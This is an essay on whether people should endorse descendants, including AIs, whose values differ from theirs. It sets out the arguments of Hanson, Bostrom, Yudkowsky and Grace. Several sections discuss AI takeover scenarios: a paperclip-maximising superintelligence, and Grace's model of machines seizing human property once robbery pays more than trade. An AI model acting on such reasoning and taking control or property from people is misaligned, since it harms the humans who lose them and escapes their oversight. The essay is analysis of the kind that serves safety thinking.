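# Whether to Endorse Descendants Whose Values Differ from Ours

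## The question and the two stances

Human values have changed many times in recorded history, and few people expect them to stop changing. People in the distant future may care about things that would baffle or appal people today, and the gap may grow wider if artificial minds come to run most of the world's affairs. Philosophers, economists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how the living should regard such successors. Some hold that descendants who win in fair competition deserve approval, or at least no opposition, whatever they value. Others hold that a future is worth wanting only if it keeps something that people now have reason to value, and that unguided competition may not keep it.

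In this debate, "descendant" means any later being that inherits from people today through genes, culture or design. Participants disagree about whether AIs qualify. Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, wrote in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that they are literally our descendants. He took the phrase "mind children" from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described machines as humanity's heirs in 1988.

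The question can arise within a single family. A woman teaches the piano, practises her religion and puts her friends ahead of her income. She learns that her great-grandchildren will be healthy, rich and numerous, and will cheat nobody. They will also think her religion silly, see no use for music, and keep in touch with people only as long as it benefits them. How should she feel about these descendants?

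She might be proud of her great-grandchildren, but pride needs some standard that they meet, and they do not meet most of hers. Perhaps the standard is winning. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) describes the idea that natural selection, like tennis, has a built-in measure of success: competition produces winners, winners leave offspring, and no further talk of values seems necessary. But a rule for winning a game does not settle whether the game is worth playing. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a plague that kills every mammal. The germs have proved fitter, but their victory is not a good thing. Or perhaps the woman is proud because the great-grandchildren are hers. That is partiality, which means giving extra weight to one's own kin or kind, and it would make her just as proud of them if they were cruel. If instead she admires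 their honesty and energy, then she shares some values with them after all, and those values are the basis of her pride.

Someone might not care whether the fourth generation of her descendants shares her values. If that is because she doesn't care about that generation at all, she must also be indifferent to learning that they will be miserable. If it is because she thinks nobody can rank one set of values above another, she has no grounds for objecting to any future or being pleased with one.

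Regret requires only that she think things could have gone better. She can regret the loss of music and still love the great-grandchildren, wish them well, and believe that she has neither the right nor the means to change them. Resistance requires more. To put her money in a trust restricted to piano lessons, or to have no children, she must think that the loss is serious and that the remedy is likely to work, morally acceptable, and worth the sacrifice. Bostrom lists similar choices for the species if evolution is heading somewhere bad: let it continue, lament it but do nothing, or steer it.

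### The two stances

The pro-competition stance is the view that descendants who win out through competition, usually within some rules, deserve endorsement, or at least no opposition, whatever they value. The pro-value stance is the view that descendants deserve endorsement only if what they value and bring about is good by standards that people today would accept if they had full information and time to think. Both labels are descriptions rather than names of schools of thought.

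Few authors hold either view in pure form. The pure pro-competition stance would require applauding a winner that won by massacre, while the pure pro-value stance would require withholding endorsement from descendants who fell short of its standards, however peaceful their rise. Some writers do come close to one end or the other. Effective accelerationists, who want technology and AI to advance as fast as possible, profess on their website faith in "the adaptation process" and no affinity for biological humans or even for the structure of the human mind. The writer Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, argues that the most neglected long-term goal is for humanity to remain human.

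The main writers on this question take positions between the two stances. Hanson is the leading advocate on the pro-competition side. In *AI Is Like Our Descendants* (2024), he writes that evolution equips creatures with two ways of relating to others, rivalry and nurture, and that people can approach advanced AI in either way. In the Quillette essay, he urges people to favour their descendants, even very different ones. Yet he also predicts there that AIs will carry on human laughter, love, music and law, so part of the essay's appeal comes from values the reader already has.

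Bostrom's 2004 paper warned that evolution could go on producing ever more complex and intelligent forms of life while eliminating every kind of being that people care about. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for predicting that superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, gave the pro-value stance its most forceful statement in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. Yet he hopes for a future full of beings whose pleasures he could not share. He and the cosmopolitan he argues against want much the same future, but they disagree about whether it would come about if nobody with human values steered towards it.

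Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, could take either side, depending on the scenario. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) he hopes for "a successor species we can be proud of" and is most willing to accept one that does not take over by force. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written a series of essays on how agents with different values should treat one another. He thinks Hanson gives too little argument for his optimism about AIs' values, but shares some of Hanson's discomfort with wanting to control what later beings will care about.

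### Four questions that run together

Participants in this debate often talk past each other because they are answering different questions. The forecasting question is what competition will produce. The evaluative question is whose standards should be used to judge the result, and how good it is by those standards. The question of permission is whether people now may prevent a future they dislike, and the question of feasibility is whether they could.

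In a 2016 exchange, Hanson and Alexander largely agreed about what a possible future would be like but disagreed about whether to welcome it. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of "ems", his word for software emulations of particular human brains. According to Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson expected the analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions held, and for at least 10% regardless. As Hanson noted in his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's description of such a world. But Alexander doubted how likely that world was and how much it would be worth. He saw labourers with part of their humanity stripped out, while Hanson saw people much like the workaholics whom everyone already admires, Alexander among them. They also differed on some facts. Alexander expected further tinkering to leave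 ems with no thoughts except about work, while Hanson held that breaks, wandering minds and even love help workers to be productive.

Feasibility is a separate difficulty. In *On Evolved Values* (2021) Hanson predicts that, given enough further selection, descendants will understand plainly that what they value is having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He sees no way to avoid it except to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation and would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He thinks the drawbacks are too great, because a static society might slowly rot. Bostrom roughly agrees on how much coordination control would require, but disagrees about whether the result would be worth having. He argues that only a "singleton", his term for a world order with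 a single decision-making power at the highest level, could direct evolution for long, since any smaller power that used resources on what it valued would fall behind rivals that did not. He thinks a singleton could leave room for novelty and experiment, and that it would be the right remedy if the default course really is bad.

People also shift from one question to another within a single answer. Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a 2023 conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace asked Hanson whether people should try to reduce the risk that their descendants forget everything now thought important. Hanson replied that doing so seemed neither feasible nor fair. These objections are separate, because control could be unfair even if it were easy, and its fairness would hardly matter if it were impossible. Neither objection addresses whether a future in which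 descendants had forgotten these things would be good.

Carlsmith distinguishes whether a future would be good from whether we may control it. For the sake of argument, he grants an extreme form of Hanson's forecast, in which human values, with no AI involved, change until they lead to a world that is worthless by present standards, even on full reflection. He accepts that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to exert more control over it, but reports that he still feels some discomfort at controlling the values of future people. These views are consistent, because a person can think an outcome terrible and still doubt that stopping it is up to them.

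### Values, selection and reflection

Evaluation depends on what counts as losing a value, and here philosophers distinguish ends from means. A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake. An instrumental value is something wanted for what it leads to. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) Yudkowsky uses the case of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin, but only because he wants her to live. In the simplest model of such a choice, the expected utility of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of the utility of each outcome times its probability given that action:

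EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Suppose a man is deciding whether to give a woman penicillin, and he assigns utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. If she has a 90% chance of living with the drug and a 30% chance without it, giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would no longer want to give it to her, but his utilities would not change. Facts can therefore settle a dispute about means between people who share the same ends, but they cannot settle a dispute about ends in the same way.

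If the piano teacher was thrifty only because she feared poverty, her rich great-grandchildren can spend freely without discarding anything she valued for its own sake. But if she valued friendship for its own sake, its disappearance is a loss however well they live. People are bad at telling what they value for its own sake from what they value as a means to something else. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson pressed Grace on this point, saying that people do not know whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. Yudkowsky, who draws very different conclusions, also thinks that people do not know what their own values are and can find out only through error-prone investigation.

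Selection is the process by which traits that help their bearers persist, grow or be copied become more common. It works on genes, customs, firms, software and anything else whose variants differ in how well they spread. Because it acts on behaviour, the creatures it shapes need not want the outcomes it favours. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that evolved brains contain a tangle of habits and desires, but behave roughly as if they held accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the surroundings where they evolved. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes how people came to care unconditionally about things that once served reproduction, so that they want novelty, for instance, whether or not it helps them breed. When conditions change, behaviour that once aided reproduction can stop doing so. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would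 donate as much as he could to sperm banks, but that hardly any man does. On this account, many of the ends that people now prize began as means to reproduction, and it is an open question whether further selection would preserve them.

Value drift is a change over time in what a lineage or society values that does not come about through reasoning its earlier members would accept. Whether a change counts as drift depends on its cause, not on whether it is good. Carlsmith considers the traditional hope that Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have changed his mind if someone had explained to him why it was wrong. If so, abolition through those arguments was not drift. If slavery had ended only because it stopped being profitable, that would have been drift, but still an improvement. People living through a change can find it hard to tell whether it is drift. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson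 said that changes in values are typically the end of a fight between factions, after which the winners have stories about why everyone should be glad of the result. He asked how far anyone can trust those stories.

Judgement on reflection keeps the pro-value stance from rejecting descendants merely because they offend present tastes. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) describes a version of this as how people would evaluate an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, deliberated carefully, and had better memories and more intelligence. The piano teacher might dislike what she first hears of her great-grandchildren but come to approve once she understood their lives, or she might disapprove more as she learned more. Nobody can run the test in full, and two people who reflect with equal care may reach different conclusions, so the standard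 is less definite than it sounds. But it does allow that people today are wrong about some things and that their descendants may know better.

The same 2003 paper contains an early version of the paperclip maximiser, the example that pro-value writers use most. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human ones, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It bears no malice, but it cares about nothing that a human could find worthwhile. Because it is also clever and prevails, it is a difficult case for the words "whatever they value" in the pro-competition stance.

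Hanson answered Grace, again in Lantz's paraphrase, that the paperclip maximiser is a cartoonish extreme and that no evolutionary setting would promote it. This forecast gives a reason to think that such a thing will not win, but leaves open whether it would deserve endorsement if it did. It also does not quite address Bostrom's story, in which the machine comes from a programming team's mistake, not from competition. A harder case for the pro-competition stance is a being that is just as empty by human standards but wins because it has dropped every activity that did not help it compete. Hanson's answer cannot exclude this case so easily.

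## 1988 to 2004: machines as heirs, and the warning that selection may remove what we value

Hans Moravec wrote *Mind Children* (1988) while running the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. He predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would usurp it, and he looked forward to the result. Hanson took the phrase "mind children" from the book.

Moravec bases his argument on how inheritance has changed. For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly everything that passed between generations. Then some animals began to learn from one another, people developed language, and libraries and computers came to store more and more information outside our genes. Machines are a product of this accumulated culture, and every year they do more of the work of maintaining it. Moravec expected them eventually to handle their own upkeep, reproduction and improvement. Culture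 could then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". Someone who identifies more with what people have learned than with their genes can see this, as Moravec did, as the family carrying on in new bodies. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) review of the book in The New Yorker, takes its title from one of Moravec's remarks.

In *After Life* (1989), Moravec also estimated when computers would match the human brain, starting from the computing power of the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying some ten results a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by a compromise of 10,000 to get ten trillion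 instructions a second for the whole brain. The computing power that a dollar could buy was growing a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, personal computers would match the brain in about forty years, soon enough that many of his readers could expect to meet these heirs.

Moravec wanted people to feel about the machines as parents feel about their children. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, the writer Charles Platt suggested to him that the machines would bring about humanity's demise. Moravec rejected the word "demise" and replied that robots would continue humanity, and would no more extinguish it than children extinguish their parents' generation.

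But he expected these children to take after their parents. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called intelligent machines children of our minds, which would grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values". He had already told Platt that robots would learn everything they knew from people and that their goals would imitate human ones, at least while people still designed them. He was less definite about values in *Mind Children*, where he allowed that an intelligent robot might be inhuman in "mental detail" but still expected it to carry on human culture. His pride is like that of a musician whose daughter becomes a better musician. It does not yet extend to heirs like the piano teacher's great-grandchildren, who have no use for music, and still less to heirs who value nothing that people value.

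Moravec's own forecasts make this likeness hard to rely on. In *After Life* he imagined people moving their minds into computers and then editing them. They would think a thousand times faster, so one of their first changes would be to make themselves slower to get bored. They would also trade memories and skills until each mind remembered mostly other people's experiences. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he predicted that robots on Earth would obey laws that people had built into them. In space, former humans and the orphaned research divisions of failed companies would redesign themselves as they pleased, and their neighbours would probably eat any that failed to keep up. Each would have a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changed. Constitutions that worked better would spread, and this selection would gradually change the moral code of the whole population.

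Moravec thought decency would survive this process because it would be useful. Beings that live very long and can remember billions of others have good reason to guard their reputations, and trustworthy ones will find more partners for joint ventures. This is a plausible argument that honesty would survive, but a much weaker one for music, play or affection, which a reliable trading partner can do without. In the same essay he remarked that "efficient, no-nonsense robots will not engage in frivolous consumption", although he was discussing where money would go, not what makes life worth living.

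Leithauser also noticed that Moravec proposed to call a robot's internal success messages "pleasure" and its danger messages "pain", but soon dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if the words meant the same for robots as for people. If they do not, a civilisation of robots could be full of success messages without containing any pleasure. Bostrom based one of his two dystopias on that possibility.

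### How progress could go wrong

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom attacks what he calls the Panglossian view, after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that everything was for the best. People who hold this view infer from the long rise from simple cells to minds, language, science and longer lives that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or machines, will keep leading somewhere good.

Bostrom doubts that the record even shows that past success was likely. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before intelligent observers evolve. Any observers would have to live on one of the remaining planets, and would see an unbroken line of successes in their past. They would see this whether success was nearly certain or extremely rare, so the record is little evidence for either. He spends most of the paper, however, on a different objection, that even if the rise of intelligence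 was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that the improvement will continue.

In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", people copy their minds into computers. (Bostrom calls these copies "uploads"; Hanson calls them ems.) Researchers learn to separate a mind into modules for arithmetic, language or planning, and firms rent out the best ones. An upload who has to do her accounts finds it cheaper to hire an arithmetic module than to do the sums herself. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and then an executive module to manage her life in line with her goals. Modules that fit a common standard can work with more partners, so they are more productive and they spread. Some uploads prefer to keep doing things for themselves, but they are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them. The result may be a world of enormously intricate systems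 in which nobody is conscious.

Bostrom compares such systems to corporations and states. Most people think a company matters only for what it does for people, and would dissolve it without remorse when it stopped being useful. An economy of such systems, without humans or other conscious creatures, could be rich and technologically advanced. Bostrom calls it an "uninhabited society" because nobody would be there to benefit.

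Moravec had described much the same process with enthusiasm. He too expected minds to swap parts until the idea of personal identity lost its present meaning. But he believed that awareness was already beginning in machines and would grow into something comparable to human consciousness. Bostrom agrees that a machine could be conscious, but sees no guarantee that the most efficient arrangement of modules would be conscious. He concedes that modules may work best in bundles about as complex as a human mind, in which case minds like ours might survive, but he finds no compelling reason to be confident of this.

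This could all happen without force or fraud. Each upload chooses what to rent, and the firms can obey the law throughout. If the result is as empty as Bostrom describes, with no one there to feel proud of, then winning by fair competition is not enough to make a successor worth endorsing.

In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the winners are conscious but have lost most of what makes consciousness worth having. Bostrom lists humour, love, art, dancing, philosophy, food, friendship and parenting among the things that people enjoy for their own sake. A taste for them helped our ancestors reproduce, but in a later economy the fittest workers may be those who do only repetitive labour, aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. This future has inhabitants, so a defender of competition can at least ask whether they mind. Bostrom claims that their world would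 be radically poorer in the qualities that give life value, not that they would suffer. A reader must share more of his values to accept this claim than to accept that an uninhabited society is worthless.

Bostrom argues that people currently have the means to enjoy themselves for reasons that may not last. Most people have little desire for offspring as such, and human children take about a decade and a half to mature. The economy has therefore grown faster than the population, and average incomes have risen. Neither limit on population growth is permanent. Cultures that prize large families can spread, and Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women had nine children on average. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days, faster than any economy could grow. Even a civilisation that expanded in every direction at the speed of light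 would gain resources only polynomially, while its population could grow exponentially. Unless someone limited reproduction, average income would fall to near subsistence, leaving agents with little to spare for activities such as poetry.

An optimist can reply that evolution has produced much that looks wasteful. Only a fit peacock can survive with an extravagant tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get fit mates. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may have survived in people as similarly hard-to-fake signals of health, status or wealth. Perhaps play, and even consciousness, would survive in the same way.

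Bostrom doubts that worthwhile display would survive, though he cannot rule it out. Many of the showiest displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates. Display may also give way to signals that use fewer resources. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. The displays that did survive might have no value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth. A future mind might show off by composing songs or by burning fuel. These doubts remove one ground for confidence without showing that worthwhile display would vanish, which is enough for Bostrom's argument that we should be agnostic about where evolution leads.

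### The effect of a small advantage

Bostrom gives no figures for how quickly one type would displace the other, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Divide a society's resources between growers, who reinvest everything they can, and enjoyers, who spend some of what they have on music and company. (Bostrom calls the enjoyers "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing.) Suppose that the growers' holdings expand by 3% a period and the enjoyers' by 2%, and that the growers start with 1% of the total. After t periods,

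growers' holdings / enjoyers' holdings = (1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^t

The two sides are equal when (1.03/1.02)^t = 99, which gives

t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 4.595 / 0.00976 ≈ 471

So the growers hold half of the total after about 470 periods and 99% after about 940. Reaching half takes nearly five centuries if a period is a year, but less than sixteen months if it is a day, which is conceivable for minds that can copy themselves at will.

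The starting share matters little compared with the size of the advantage. Growers who began with a millionth of the total would take about 1,420 periods to reach half, only three times as long. Growers who expanded by 2.1% instead of 3% would need about 4,700 periods.

By the time the enjoyers' share falls to half of the total, their holdings have grown about 11,000-fold. Bostrom notes that the losers of such a competition may run out of resources and die out, or may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as an ever smaller fraction of the whole. He counts even the second outcome as a disaster, because the growers would have taken resources that enjoyers could have put to better use. Someone who wants there to be people who live well, but does not need them to fill the universe, might disagree and be content with a rich and secure minority. But the minority's wealth depends on growth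 that cannot continue forever. If the total stopped growing and the growers kept their relative advantage, any gain for them would be a loss for the enjoyers.

The model assumes that the growers' advantage stays constant, that both sides compete for the same resources, that nobody changes sides, and that no policy interferes. If rest and affection make workers more productive, as Hanson thinks they would for ems, the growers' advantage may shrink or even reverse. If enjoyers have a niche in which growers do badly, the enjoyers' share can settle well above zero, and biologists know several kinds of selection that sustain variety like this. If one grower in a hundred took up music each period, and no enjoyer gave it up, the growers' share would stop rising. A tax that cut the growers' expansion from 3% to 2% would hold them at 1% of the total for as long as it lasted.

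### Changing what selection rewards

Moravec gave different answers about whether anyone could steer evolution. In *Mind Children* he borrowed Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker and wrote that people could now see well enough to guide its hand. Seven years later he told Platt that people like himself were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Bostrom thought the outcome depended on whether people acted together.

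One option is to stop growers from arising. Uploads could prevent copying errors by checking each copy against the original, but minds also change as they learn, mature and combine with others. To prevent every unwelcome change, a society might have to forbid all experimentation, and Bostrom thinks such a static world undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

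The alternative is to change the fitness function, the rule linking an agent's traits to how fast its kind spreads. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already form part of that rule. Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing than ban it, since it is often the most efficient way to do a job, and he would use subsidies to help conscious, pleasure-loving minds stay competitive. He would not act against every agent that lacks these qualities. Unconscious robots that owned property might add more to the world's resources than they took, leaving the conscious, pleasure-loving minds better off.

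Bostrom doubts that enjoyers would be safe without a subsidy, even if they could pay for their own pleasures, as a free-market economist might suggest. Powerful growers might rob them or lobby for laws that had the same effect. Growers would also be first to reach the resources of space, which nobody yet owns. The enjoyers' own preferences might drift over the ages. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want the good life to survive into the distant future, but each spends the money on something else because they can see that one contribution makes almost no difference.

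Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could collect the tax, because selection would otherwise start again among countries. A government that expected to fall behind might drop its tax long before any rival overtook it.

This conclusion is less drastic than it sounds because Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that secured its own enforcement. He does rule out a lasting balance among independent powers, but for that he again needs the growth model's assumptions that the powers compete for the same resources and that those that grow faster can turn their growth into control.

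Bostrom himself weakens the case when he considers open conflict. Unlike plants, intelligent agents can negotiate and form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to prove that they had committed themselves permanently. Some enjoyers could then bargain their way into the winning coalition before the fighting ended, so their type would survive despite being less efficient. Bostrom replies that such a permanent coalition would itself be a singleton, reached through needless bloodshed.

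Bostrom does not say that either dystopia will happen, and he sees no strong reason to think that evolution leads there by default or that it does not. Even if it does, he treats what to do now as a separate question, because a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. If a singleton went wrong, it would have no neighbours to resist it, take in its refugees or show that another way of life works better. He hopes that it could intervene only when some development threatened its constitution, but a tyrant could use the same power. Hanson, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper, later judged that such control was not worth its drawbacks.

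Someone could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still prefer to wait for evidence about which way selection is heading. The risk of waiting depends on how fast minds can multiply. With human children, there would be centuries to notice the trend and respond, but with uploads, those that copied themselves fastest might be the majority before anyone had agreed on a tax to restrain them.

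## 2009 to 2012: shared law instead of shared values

Bostrom's remedy required a power strong enough to tax any kind of mind that threatened to crowd out the good life. In "Prefer Law to Values", a blog post of October 10, 2009, Hanson argued that people could ask much less of their successors. He thought robots could have any values, as long as they and humans lived under a law that both accepted. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the post among his main writings on aligning AI with human aims.

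Hanson had just asked his law and economics undergraduates what sort of future robots they would like. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill, with no values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all human privileges. He had also attended a workshop of two dozen experts. Most of them would accept powerful, high-status robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were judging robots by the wrong criteria.

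He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Apart from wanting to be near friends, most people would look for a place where their skills were in demand, the things they liked were cheap, and they were safe from violence and theft. Hardly anyone would look for a nation of short, sickly, slow-witted people, or choose by the inhabitants' answers to the World Values Survey. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about demand for their skills, but just as much about prices and safety. A country admitting immigrants should likewise want capable, law-abiding people who make good partners, and would gain nothing by picking feeble ones to look down on.

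Hanson acknowledged that other people's values matter a little. A keen hiker may dislike newcomers who crowd the trails but welcome those who share her taste in food, because local shops will stock more of what she likes. In a democracy, immigrants might vote to overturn the law under which everyone prospers, and very unhappy ones might revolt. But he expected peace and productivity to matter far more in most cases.

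Hanson argued that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people are like a country admitting immigrants and should want the most capable law-abiding robots they can get. Once robots far surpass them, people would be more like retirees, with few skills to sell, and would depend on the robots to respect their property. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, people could live on their savings for a long time in a comfortable "if not central" place.

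The piano teacher's great-grandchildren, who are rich and honest but have no interest in music, pass this test easily. The test allows any competition within the law, so a successor may outwork, outbid and outnumber everyone else, but may not rob or kill them. This excludes Bostrom's plague and is close to Alexander's later condition that a successor should not take over by force.

The analogy with choosing a country has two weaknesses. The emigrant can ignore survey results about people's values because the people in every country on her list already share so much with her: they feel pain, love their children and get bored. She is also asking only how well she would live there, and she could live comfortably among neighbours whose own lives are empty.

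One commenter asked why engineers who can make robots value obedience to the law should not give them other good values too. Hanson's argument is strongest if robots do not need to value the law at all, because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Most of the later argument depended on whether robots would have this incentive to obey.

### Three fears about strangers

Hanson opposed the view of the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010) argued that if a powerful AI ever had the wrong values, people could expect a disaster by their own standards, even if the AI was not hostile. He wrote that if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

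In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson called this an unhealthy obsession with the values of foreigners. He could find only three reasons to fear robots with different values, all of which also apply to other people: distrust of strangers, losing out to richer rivals, and war or theft.

Hanson thought that evolution explained the fear of strangers without justifying it. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted as they did. Since then people have developed trade, contracts, laws and treaties, which work between parties who differ widely. Each side must be able to translate the other's language and know what behaviour to expect, but the two sides can want quite different things.

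Richer rivals are a danger mainly when they want the same scarce things. Hanson gives the example of people a century ago who had a strong inherited preference for working with horses and could see that cars would replace horses. Their wages were going to fall relative to other people's. For many purposes this would not matter, because what counts is how much a wage can buy, but richer buyers might outbid them for houses with sea views. It helps here if the rivals have different values, since rich people who prefer mountains would not compete for those houses.

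Some people fear that their descendants will be unable to afford to live. Hanson replied that interest rates had long been high and typical wages were far above subsistence, so modest savings and secure property could support many descendants. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $131,500 in a century. But if the prices of land and energy rise just as fast, the larger sum buys no more of either. Like the enjoyers in Bostrom's growth problem, the savers would also spend some of their returns, so their share of the total would keep shrinking. Hanson does not mind a small share if it is enough to live on.

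He noted in passing that the horses fared much worse than the people who loved them, because most horses could not earn their keep. If machines can someday do all human work more cheaply, people's labour may become worth as little as the horses' labour did. Unlike the horses, people would still own property, so the argument depends on that property staying safe.

Hanson admitted that nobody could guarantee that shared law would prevent war and theft. Both had declined greatly over several centuries, but the trend might not last. He argued that the decline owed little to sympathy between distant peoples and much more to better ways of making commitments and monitoring important acts. So he thought anyone worried about future theft should improve these methods rather than prepare to exterminate the other side first.

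After reading the comments, Hanson added that worrying about how much robots' values differed overall distracted people from two better priorities, though he did not think robots harmless or their values irrelevant. The first was for humans and robots to live mixed together, so that many natural alliances would include both. The second was for them to use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace within each group and between them, with as few formal distinctions as possible. This conflicts with Bostrom's use of taxes and subsidies to favour some kinds of mind over others. Hanson had already warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise, because they would set uploads apart from everyone else.

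### What a lawful future could lack

In January 2009, nine months before "Prefer Law to Values", Yudkowsky argued in "Value is Fragile" that human value has several parts, and that losing any one of certain parts would ruin almost everything.

One such part is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all of human morality except this wish. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, in every region of space it can reach. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made an important discovery when it has done neither. He also imagines an agent that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits he does not know whether this is possible. Its world would resemble Bostrom's uninhabited society,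 but the cause would be an omission from the agent's values instead of competition.

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but simple arithmetic brings out the claim. Suppose a future has a score between 0 and 1 on each of ten components of value, v₁ to v₁₀. If its worth is the average score, then nine perfect scores and one zero make it worth 0.9. If its worth W is the product,

W = v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₀

the same future is worth nothing. A future that scored 0.9 on every component would be worth 0.9 as an average but only about 0.35 as a product. Yudkowsky's thesis needs only some components to multiply in this way, and he says himself that not every loss would be fatal.

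His case is strongest for consciousness, since many people would agree that nothing else counts if no one is there to experience it. Losing humour would be sad but would leave love and learning. The mind that replays one experience is harder to judge, because someone who values only pleasure could regard endlessly repeated pleasure as a triumph. How fragile value is therefore depends partly on which values one starts with.

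Yudkowsky argues that intelligence does not require boredom, so even a very intelligent mind might not find endless repetition pointless. An efficient agent will try new things for as long as the search is worthwhile, and then stick with the best option it has found. He regards people's desire for novelty for its own sake as an accident of how they evolved. Chalmers connects this issue with a dispute between David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values, and Immanuel Kant, who thought that reason favours some values over others. If Kant was right, and intelligence goes with rationality, smarter successors might be morally better too. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain.

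Hanson was not convinced by Yudkowsky's post and asked in the comments whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values the first time. Yudkowsky answered that people call the outcome lucky because they judge it by the values it gave them. This also explains why they should not expect a different process to produce the same values.

The shared law Hanson favours would not prevent the losses Yudkowsky describes. A law-abiding paperclip maximiser could buy land, honour every contract and turn everything it owned into paperclips. Hanson's human retirees would be safe, but the world outside their property would contain almost nothing they cared about. According to Yudkowsky, good things exist because someone who values them works to create them. Laws against robbery and murder do not ensure that such people will control much of the future.

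Hanson's proposal protects people alive now and whatever they leave to their heirs. Yudkowsky also wants the rest of the future to be worth having.

### Sharing concern and checking rules

Katja Grace, the AI researcher who would question Hanson about drift in 2023, wrote two replies to his argument for law. In one, she distinguished two things people might mean by shared values. If two people each want pleasure for themselves, they want the same kind of thing, but neither has any reason to care whether the other gets it, so for most purposes they might as well have different tastes. People who want AIs to share human values hope instead that AIs will care about what happens to humans.

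Grace thought this concern would in principle be worth far more than trade. A person can gain a lot by trading with the world economy, but would gain much more if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing them. A trading partner supplies only what someone can pay for, so concern matters most to people with nothing to sell. Hanson expects humans will eventually have little to sell except what they already own.

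Still, Grace agreed with him that laws would get much more attention than values, and that they should. People watching an AI cleverer than they are cannot predict how it will pursue its aims, so they cannot easily tell from its behaviour what those aims are. They can more easily check whether it has followed a rule. She compared AIs to companies. A firm that customers pay to make cheap red paint may find a clever method that pollutes their water. Outsiders can find out, with some effort, whether the firm gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but they could hardly tell whether its break policy was close to the best by some agreed set of values. Societies therefore control companies mainly through laws.

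This argument depends on Grace's assumption that AI would improve in steps and that no single agent would become more powerful than all of human society for a long time. If the first advanced AI quickly took control of everything, she agreed that its values would probably be the thing to focus on.

### When robbery pays

In her other reply, Grace asked why machines far stronger than people would keep obeying a law that protected people. She had expected law to fail once AI became much more powerful, but had partly changed her mind. At first glance, she wrote, a creature that can take someone's property will do so if the property is worth more, after the cost of stealing it, than anything the owner might produce with it. In symbols, robbery pays if

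V − C > D

where V is the robber's gain from having the property, C is the cost of seizing it, and D is the value to the robber of continued dealings with the owner.

Suppose a group of machines could gain 100 units by seizing some people's land. At first they would lose 20 units in the seizure, leaving a net gain of 80. Trading with the owners would gain them 90, so they do better to trade. Later the machines become stronger and learn to do the owners' work themselves. They would now lose only 5 units by seizing the land and gain only 10 by trading. Seizure would therefore gain them 95 units, 85 more than trade, even though their values have not changed.

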